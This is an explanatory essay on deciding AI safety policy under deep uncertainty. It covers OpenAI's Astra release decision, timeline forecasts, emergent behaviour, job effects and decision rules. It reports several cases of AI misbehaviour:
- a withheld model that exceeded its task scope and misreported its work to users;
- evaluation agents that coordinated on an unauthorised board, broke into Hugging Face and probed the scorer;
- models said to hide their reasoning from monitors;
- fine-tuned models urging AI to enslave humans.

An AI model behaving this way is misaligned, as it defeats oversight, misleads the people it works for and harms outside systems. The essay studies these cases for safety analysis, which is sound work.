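# Deciding on AI Safety under Uncertainty: Caution or Diversity of Approaches

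## What does it mean to decide about AI under deep uncertainty?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study and practice of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them or the systems act in ways their developers did not intend. Much of the field is technical, but companies and governments also have to decide which systems to build, who may use them and on what terms. They must decide before anyone knows how fast the technology will advance, how new systems will behave or how their widespread use will affect society. Some people conclude that developers should hold back dangerous systems until someone has shown them to be safe. Others conclude that no single authority knows enough to choose the path for everyone, and that society should try many approaches at once.

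### The decision on Astra

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, faced a decision of this kind in the summer of 2026. It is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which the company has said in advance that stronger safeguards apply. The decision concerned the threshold for "Critical" ability in cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

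OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had this level of cyber capability. OpenAI had not established that Astra had it, either. The evidence was test results a few days old and expert opinion. OpenAI continued testing Astra but paused internal work on it that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

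Twenty-five days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. In one assessment, Astra had chained several flaws to break out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI still judged its safeguards good enough for release, but at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published at the launch, describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company withheld a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks or report its work to users accurately enough.

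### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished two kinds of ignorance that people confuse in everyday language. He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. A fire insurer cannot predict whose house will burn down, but it can estimate how many out of a hundred thousand will. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is too unusual. Later writers call this Knightian uncertainty, where the possible outcomes are clear enough but their probabilities are unknown.

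Some figures in the Astra case look like measures of risk. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests on a set of tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. OpenAI gives 59 per cent for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's figure is a frequency in a known group of instances. It is the probability that the next attack will fail only if the attacker draws from the same set, and real attackers look for attacks the set leaves out. The chance that someone will use Astra to disable a hospital network, for example, is a matter of Knightian uncertainty. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, so there was no series of comparable releases from which to calculate that chance.

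Knight wrote that the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable odds makes no difference to conduct when only a single case is at issue, because the person deciding turns an opinion into odds anyway and acts on them. A Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of belief, would agree, because OpenAI's staff could have named the odds at which they would bet on a serious attack. But Knight also thought that sensible people seldom treat one case as wholly isolated, since errors over many cases partly cancel out. His one exception was a decision that puts a person's whole fortune or life at stake. People disagree about whether any decision about AI falls under that exception.

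Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the model that links actions to outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* adds disagreement about how to value the outcomes, which can persist even among people who agree on every fact. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, describes much the same condition as "great" uncertainty, where decision-makers do not know several things at once, such as the outcomes, the options open to them, or even where the problem begins and ends. She writes about narrow AI in public services but allows that some of her reasoning applies to more general systems.

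The Astra decision fits this description in at least one respect. OpenAI holds that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers reach them. A critic could reply that defenders have to fix every flaw while an attacker needs only one, and that many organisations take months to install a fix. Both sides can accept every test result and still disagree about how a release would affect the number of successful attacks. A better estimate of Astra's abilities would not settle that disagreement.

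Researchers working on such problems have therefore shifted attention away from prediction. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions today would serve long-term interests across a wide range of plausible futures, rather than what the long-term future will bring. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that advice built on predictions can, under these conditions, undermine trust and hinder good decisions. How people set up the choice also matters, and Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that the applied methods pay far more attention to this than standard decision theory does. Someone who saw the Astra decision as a choice between releasing the model and withholding it would have missed the option OpenAI took, a general release with restricted access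 to the most dangerous abilities.

### Timelines, emergent behaviour and social effects

Decisions about AI involve at least three separate kinds of uncertainty. One is about when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Estimates of these dates are called timelines. Forecasters disagree widely about them, and the dates matter because they determine how long institutions have to prepare.

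Emergent behaviour is behaviour of an AI system, or of many interacting systems, that the developers neither designed nor predicted. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, explain why it is hard to foresee even when progress looks regular. As developers add data, computing power and model size, a model's average error in training falls fairly smoothly, but this trend does not show which practical abilities will appear. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), for example, was similar in structure to earlier models but larger, and it turned out to be able to pick up a new task from a few examples.

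Unforeseen behaviour can also be harmful. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's own cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test based on the incident, with decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of trials, and OpenAI reports that Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI wrote the test after it had seen the behaviour. A clean result is also weaker evidence if a model can recognise that it is being watched. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed sources who describe advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors, though outsiders cannot check that account.

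The third object is what happens once large numbers of people use the technology. Nordström, following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, observes that engineers can sometimes predict a technology quite well, but that its social effects are much harder to predict, as with the telephone and the Internet. One reason is feedback. Kolt and colleagues describe algorithms that forecast house prices. Buyers and sellers act on the forecasts, prices move, and the new prices feed into the next forecasts. Laboratory tests of the algorithm could not have measured this effect beforehand, because it arises from the algorithm's interaction with the market.

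Someone could know one of these things without knowing the others. A person with a reliable date for transformative AI would still know little about how such systems would behave or who would lose work because of them. The three also differ in how much investigation can help. In Hansson's classification, as Nordström reports it, more information can resolve uncertainty about facts but will not necessarily reduce uncertainty about what is possible. A few weeks of testing settled the factual question of whether Astra could break into a hardened browser, but the tests could not show what inventive people might do with that ability over the following years.

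### How strict, and how many deciders

The argument for caution starts from the possibility that advanced AI will cause very large, irreversible harm. No one can say how likely this is. Kolt and colleagues add that by the time people properly understand a system's abilities and effects, it may be too late to intervene. On this argument, anyone who wants to build or release such a system should have to show that it is safe, and the authorities should restrain them until they do.

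The argument for diversity starts from the same ignorance and concludes that no single body should decide for everyone. If nobody knows which path is safe, neither does the regulator or company that would choose it. If a single authority chooses wrongly, everyone bears the consequences, whereas many bodies with different methods and rules can compare results and correct one another.

These positions do not match the two camps in the public debate of 2026. CBS News contrasts Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who favour slowing down, with opponents such as Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, who dismisses "doomsday narratives". Other opponents fear that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. These opponents argue that the danger is small or that delay would do too much harm. A supporter of diversity can reject both arguments and still distrust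 a single decision-maker.

Caution and diversity answer different questions. Caution concerns how much a developer must show before it may go ahead, and diversity concerns how many bodies get to decide. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) treats centralisation and strength of enforcement as separate dimensions and compares four existing regimes on both. Aviation is highly centralised and strictly enforced, while climate policy, organic food labelling and open-source software are all more or less decentralised, with weaker enforcement. This pattern helps to explain why people treat the two questions as one, and Schiff warns that some combinations are more workable than others. But four cases show only what has been common, and both centralised and decentralised systems can have strict or weak enforcement.

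A global treaty that halted the development of the most advanced AI would be strict and concentrated. Some proposals that Schiff reviews would create a body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check whether states comply. Senator Bernie Sanders has pursued a national version, a law that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in virtually every field (Fortune, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*, he has proposed twenty years in prison for anyone who develops superintelligence.

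Rules can be just as strict when authority is dispersed. Suppose a company needed the consent of three separate bodies to release a model. If each body independently had a 0.8 probability of approving a given model, the model would pass with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. If approval from any one body were enough, the probability would rise to 1 − (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or about 0.99. The difference comes entirely from the rule for combining their votes. (If all three relied on the same evidence and always agreed, both figures would be 0.8.) Astra's release did not work this way. OpenAI promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model, but it judged the results against its own framework.

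A light national rule that overrides stricter local ones is lenient and concentrated. In the United States this is called preemption, and Schiff counts federal attempts to ban state regulation among the signs of interest in central control. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted in December 2025 that one such attempt had just been dropped from the annual defence bill. The promise to "self-police" that technology executives later made at the White House would also be lenient and concentrated if Congress barred the states from requiring more.

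The same Transformer article describes a case that is both lenient and dispersed. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released v3.2 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's documentation, though the company may have run some without publishing them. Users can easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. Transformer thought v3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous, so the case illustrates a lenient and dispersed approach more than any harm from it.

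Real arrangements rarely fit in one cell. OpenAI alone decided about Astra, so authority was concentrated inside the company, but its rivals decide about their own models, so authority across the industry is dispersed. Strictness can also vary between stages. Mills describes a debate at OpenAI and Anthropic over whether to keep the strongest models for internal use, which would be strict about release and permissive about training. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that the United Nations is urging countries to adopt a common framework on AI risks. Such a framework would move authority towards the centre and could be strict or lax.

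### Diversity of what?

Diversity of approaches can mean many research methods, many regulators or many developers, and an argument for one of these does not by itself support the others.

Several research methods can coexist inside one company or under a world authority. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests, uses classifiers to screen for misuse, and monitors the model's written reasoning and actions. The argument for combining these safeguards is that they may fail for different reasons. If the sources Mills cites are right about concealed reasoning, monitors that rely on written reasoning become much less useful, but refusals or checks on actions may still work.

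According to Schiff's summary of earlier research, decentralised regulators may be less prone to failure and to capture by the industry they oversee, and they can respond better to local needs. Central regulators can be cheaper and better at coordination. These points don't bear directly on research methods, since ten regulators could all require the same safety technique.

Supporters of many developers have to argue on other grounds, such as competition or the danger of leaving a powerful technology in the hands of one firm. They also have to address the added risk, because every additional developer is one more organisation that could release something nobody can recall. Having many firms doesn't guarantee variety either. Kolt and colleagues point out that many products are built on a few foundation models, general-purpose models that other firms adapt, so a small defect in one of them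 can spread to every product built on it. Ten companies that adapt the same model share its flaws, and a regulator who counted them as ten independent safeguards would overestimate the protection.

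## How uncertain are AI timelines, emergent behaviour and social effects?

Researchers measure AI progress closely, but their timelines still differ by decades. They can often explain a surprising behaviour after seeing it, but they seldom predict it. Economists' detailed employment records cover only the first few years of widespread AI use.

### Three forecasts of different events

Most timeline forecasts estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but forecasters define AGI differently and attach different conditions to their dates.

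The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

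Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, and would give even odds only for a date some years later. The 2050 figure is therefore easy to misread as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who takes part, gives earlier dates. Its median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction. In July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting site needs verifiable criteria. These narrow the target and probably make the dates earlier.

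The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

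Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. An unreleased system inside one company could meet the AI Futures Project's criteria, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute requires a system that customers can buy at a tolerable price. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

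Different definitions do not explain the whole gap. The expert panel's figures imply about a 20 per cent chance by 2039, while the AI Futures Project gives at least a 35 per cent chance of a similar level of ability before 2028. The two forecasts are compatible only if AI takes a very long time to get from the laboratory to the market. The panel also answered six months earlier, before some of the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast was available.

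### Why nobody can validate the long forecasts

AGI has not arrived, so forecasters cannot check their predicted dates against the actual one, as weather forecasters can check thousands of forecasts against the weather. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters with a good record on short-term questions may not be as accurate about AGI. In one forecasting tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured discussion.

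Forecasters could instead check intermediate steps using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, but these become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent. GPT-4 reached 86.4 per cent in 2023, close to human experts, and many later models have scored in the high 80s. A test on which most good models get similar marks is little help in judging which is better, or by how much. Scores can also rise because the questions have leaked into training data.

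Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues report that even within one definition, a different framing can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. That is about as far as a year of real progress moved the 2047 figure, which had been 2060 in a survey a year earlier.

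The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with wording too. It revised its report after criticism of a question about its expert panel's own future verdict, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel. The 2026 question on AGI also depends on such a verdict. A panelist might expect AGI in 2045 but think colleagues will take another five years to admit it.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

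### A steady index and unstable dates

Measured progress has been steadier than the forecasts. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can keep rising after individual tests saturate. The best score on the index rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, used a similar rate of 15 points a year.

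The project's dates moved much more than that. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, had pushed his estimate for AGI back from about 2027 to about 2030. By April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for an "automated coder" had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The index cannot determine when that will happen, because nobody knows which score corresponds to the milestone.

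In a simple model in the August update, the forecast date for an automated coder depends heavily on the inputs. The model assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals, where *u* is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the starting value of *u* at 2, the doubling time at five months and the value for an automated coder at 20. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, giving a date of spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, a figure based on surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date is late 2027. If *u* starts at only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, *u* − 1 has to grow 475-fold, which takes until spring 2030 at five months per doubling.

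The group also extrapolated from company revenue and from time horizons, the length of tasks (measured by how long they take humans) that AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the parameters for all three, and according to the update, its authors may have leaned towards their existing views.

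People can at least check short-term forecasts, and most of these have underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel expected the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

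### Is progress speeding up?

The steady trend may already be ending at Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

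One measurement behind this conclusion used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't account for the choice of method, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other companies. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

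Outsiders cannot fully check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. The published evidence includes informal polls, to which METR gave very little weight, in which employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. In METR's own controlled trial in 2025, experienced programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI tools but believed they had worked 20 per cent faster. A later METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

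Lifland and colleagues converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. (If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, the acceleration is 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November had been under 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model. They concede that the model was wrong and are unsure why. One of their new estimates keeps the old model but discards every simulated future that does not match METR's figure. This gives a median date of February 2027, but it depends on a small set of runs from a model that had just been badly wrong. Their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

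Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite lesson from data on real work inside OpenAI. The length of research task that AI could complete there with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's chart implied. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a program can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not published comparable detail. His evidence and METR's therefore concern different companies as well as different tasks, and both could be correct.

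People who accept METR's report interpret it differently. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He rejects any plan that fails either if AI advances that quickly or if it takes longer.

### Behaviour nobody designed

Uncertainty about emergent behaviour is harder to express as a date or a probability. Researchers disagreed early on about whether new abilities really appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) lists abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, and argues that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the tests. Performance improved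 smoothly when they measured the probability a model gave to the right answer, instead of marking its answer right or wrong.

Marking only whole answers as right or wrong can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump in ability. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>5</sup>. If *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3 per cent to 17 per cent to 59 per cent.

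The reply helps forecasters only if someone measured the ability beforehand. Users also often need every part of an answer to be correct. A cyberattack that gets nine out of ten steps right may achieve nothing, so gradual improvement at each step can still lead to a sudden increase in damage.

Kolt and colleagues describe a later surprise, when OpenAI's o3 model solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark. Earlier models had managed 2 per cent, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to resist AI for several years. However, Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that the contributing mathematicians did not know this. This makes the size of the jump hard to interpret. Tao still underestimated the pace of progress, since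 Epoch declared even the hardest tier of FrontierMath saturated in September 2026.

A model can also acquire tendencies that its training data do not obviously contain. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, so the flawed code alone cannot explain it.

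Other researchers soon made the effect easier to produce and to reverse. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) linked the behaviour to patterns of internal activity that they associated with a "toxic persona". Training on a few hundred harmless answers restored normal behaviour.

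All of this happened within about four months of the first paper, so research can reduce this kind of uncertainty quickly once somebody has noticed the behaviour. We can infer little about ordinary models from the percentages, because the experimenters chose bad training data and, in the first study, questions likely to reveal the effect. But the results show that a developer who checked only the newly trained skill could miss changes in the model's other behaviour.

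The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 involved agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents in the cyber evaluation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

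Testing one agent alone could not have revealed this cooperation. A single incident cannot show how often groups of agents will behave this way, and the conditions of a cyber evaluation differ from those of ordinary office work. But the incident does show that isolation can fail among hundreds of agents at once, so developers can no longer treat that possibility as only theoretical.

### Effects on work and society

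The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among young workers. In an August 2026 update of their Stanford research, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In the update's title, they also state that there is no widespread displacement. A Danish study cited by Sarma and colleagues likewise found minimal effects on the labour market, although its data end in early 2024, before most of today's AI agents existed.

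These findings are compatible. Suppose workers in their early twenties hold 5 per cent of the jobs in an exposed occupation. If their employment fell by 19 per cent and nobody else's changed, total employment in the occupation would fall by less than 1 per cent. A change of that size could easily go unnoticed in national statistics, even though it would matter a great deal to people looking for a first job. The gap alone does not prove that AI caused it, since companies also cut junior hiring for other reasons.

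The effect on productivity also depends on the task. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants using GPT-4 completed more tasks and did them better than those without it when the tasks were within the model's abilities, but did substantially worse when they were not. A firm that adopts AI has to find out which of its tasks AI can help with, and may have to reorganise its work before it gains much.

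Economists call such a delay the productivity J-curve. A new general-purpose technology first requires years of investment in training, equipment and new ways of working, and the gains appear later. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Still, one would expect small effects today both if AI will never matter much to the economy and if it is early in a J-curve, so these effects give little reason to prefer either view.

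Expert opinion leans towards large effects. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's social impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance to level 8, the level of electricity, and another 35 per cent to levels 9 and 10, which include agriculture and the rise of humans. They agreed less on whether the effects would be good. Asked about the next 20 years in the United States, 57.5 per cent expected a positive impact overall, but 68.4 per cent thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, an effect that employment records would not show.

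### What evidence could settle by the end of 2028

We should soon be able to check the AI Futures Project's latest forecast. It will have failed if development continues without a major slowdown and no superhuman AI researcher has appeared by the end of 2027. It would then be one of the field's first forecasts of such an important milestone to be resolved, though a miss by a year would not prove right those who expect AGI in 2050. A deliberate slowdown would leave the forecast untested, because it applies only if there isn't one.

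Companies could settle part of the dispute about acceleration sooner, because their internal records already contain much of the relevant evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend that frontier developers use a standard measure of how much of their AI research is done by AI systems. If Anthropic published data like OpenAI's on real tasks, readers could see whether METR and Naam disagree about the pace of progress or are describing two different companies. Commercial secrecy is the main obstacle, as Anthropic's redactions show.

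Laboratories can also find out fairly quickly how far emergent misalignment extends, because the experiments need only small models and training datasets. They can observe large groups of agents to learn what makes unauthorised cooperation more likely. This work will improve tests for known behaviours, but not for those nobody has yet imagined.

Employment records over the next two years should show whether the gap for young workers widens, closes or spreads to older ones, but probably not how AI will change the economy in the long run. Sarma and colleagues think that question may stay open until people can observe how the regulations, habits and physical limits that slow adoption today affect far more capable systems.

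## Which decision rules favour caution, and which favour a mixture?

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several rules for setting AI policy while these disputes remain open. Two people who agree on the facts and want the same things can still choose different policies because they follow different rules.

### Four rules

The economist Charles Manski (2026) describes the usual starting point in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*. The decision-maker lists the available options and the "states of nature", or ways the world might be, and gives each option a value in each state. An option is dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Decision theorists agree on rejecting dominated options.

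That test often rules out few options. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies problems in which even unlimited data would not show which treatment is better. It proves that, in the setting it covers, no procedure for turning data into a choice is dominated, however strange. People therefore need a further rule to choose between procedures.

Under expected value, the decision-maker multiplies each option's value in each state by that state's probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. A decision-maker using maximin doesn't need probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

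Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, also doesn't require probabilities. An option's regret in a given state is how far it falls short of the best option for that state. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Robust decision-making is more a method of analysis than a formula. Analysts using it look for options that do acceptably well across many scenarios.

### An illustrative table

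Suppose a government has three options. Under Permit, developers may release AI systems unless someone shows they are dangerous. Under Restrict, a single authority bars the most powerful systems until their developers show they are safe. Under Mixed, the government allows some uses, limits others, and lets several bodies apply different safeguards.

The government also lists three states. In the benign state, AI brings large benefits and little harm. In the troublesome state, it causes serious harm from which society can recover. In the third state, advanced AI causes a catastrophe unless somebody prevents it. The payoffs below are illustrative, not estimates.

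| State | Permit | Mixed | Restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 100 | 70 | 20 |
| Troublesome | −50 | 20 | 15 |
| AI catastrophe | −1,000 | −400 | −20 |

No option is dominated, since each is the best in one state. If the probabilities are 69 per cent for benign, 30 per cent for troublesome and 1 per cent for catastrophe, Mixed has an expected value of 0.69 × 70 + 0.30 × 20 − 0.01 × 400, or 50.3. Permit has an expected value of 44 and Restrict 18.1, so the government would choose Mixed if it maximised expected value.

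If the probabilities are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, Restrict is worth 14.5, Mixed 8 and Permit −55, so Restrict is the best choice. If the probability of the troublesome state stays at 30 per cent, the best choice changes from Mixed to Restrict when the probability of catastrophe reaches about 8.5 per cent.

Maximin gives Restrict at once. The worst payoffs are −1,000 for Permit, −400 for Mixed and −20 for Restrict. For minimax regret, subtract each payoff from the best payoff in its row:

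| Regret | Permit | Mixed | Restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Troublesome | 70 | 0 | 5 |
| AI catastrophe | 980 | 380 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 980 | 380 | 80 |

Restrict again ranks first. It forgoes 80 points if AI turns out to be benign, much less than the 380 points that Mixed could lose.

### Adding a catastrophe to the list

A fourth possible state is that the authority enforcing the restrictions abuses its power, for example by using AI that it denies to everyone else to stay in office. The payoffs are −50 for Permit, −200 for Mixed and −1,000 for Restrict, which gives the authority the most power to abuse.

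Permit and Restrict now have the same worst payoff, −1,000, while the worst for Mixed is still −400. The largest regrets are 980 for Permit, 380 for Mixed and 950 for Restrict. Maximin and minimax regret therefore both favour Mixed. The choice changed only because the government added another catastrophe to its list, with the dangers of AI unchanged.

The expected-value ranking can change too, but only if the new state is likely enough. At probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, Restrict led Mixed by 6.5 points. Moving about 0.9 percentage points of probability from the benign state to the abuse state eliminates that lead. The other two rules would give the same answer even if the chance of abuse were one in a million.

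So anyone who supports restriction with a worst-case rule has to defend the list as well as the rule. If the mere possibility of an AI catastrophe is enough to put it on the list, the possibility of abuse should be enough too. But with abuse on the list, both worst-case rules would still favour Restrict if abuse under Restrict meant a loss of 300 points instead of 1,000. The dispute would then be about how bad each catastrophe could get, which people can argue about without agreeing on any probabilities.

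The table also assumes that restrictions work almost perfectly. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, doubts that even 99 per cent reliable prevention would contain every failure in a complex system. Suppose restrictions drove development into secret projects with poor safeguards, so that Restrict had a payoff of −500 in the AI catastrophe. Maximin and minimax regret would then pick Mixed even with no abuse state on the list.

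No list of possible states can be complete. Manski explains that decision theory covers only "known unknowns" and assumes the decision-maker does not consider that unlisted states might exist. Nordström concludes that AI policy cannot rely on traditional decision theory, because it presupposes a clear set of options and outcomes. Her objection counts against all three rules, since expected value also needs a list of states before anyone can assign probabilities to them.

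Listing more scenarios does not necessarily help either. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) prove that if a planner has to set *n* continuous quantities, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the result, under standard assumptions about the shape of the costs. A regulator deciding only how much computing power to allow for untested systems could list two hundred scenarios, and at most two of them would determine the answer. They conclude that planners who use minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities may end up relying on a similarly arbitrary choice of scenarios.

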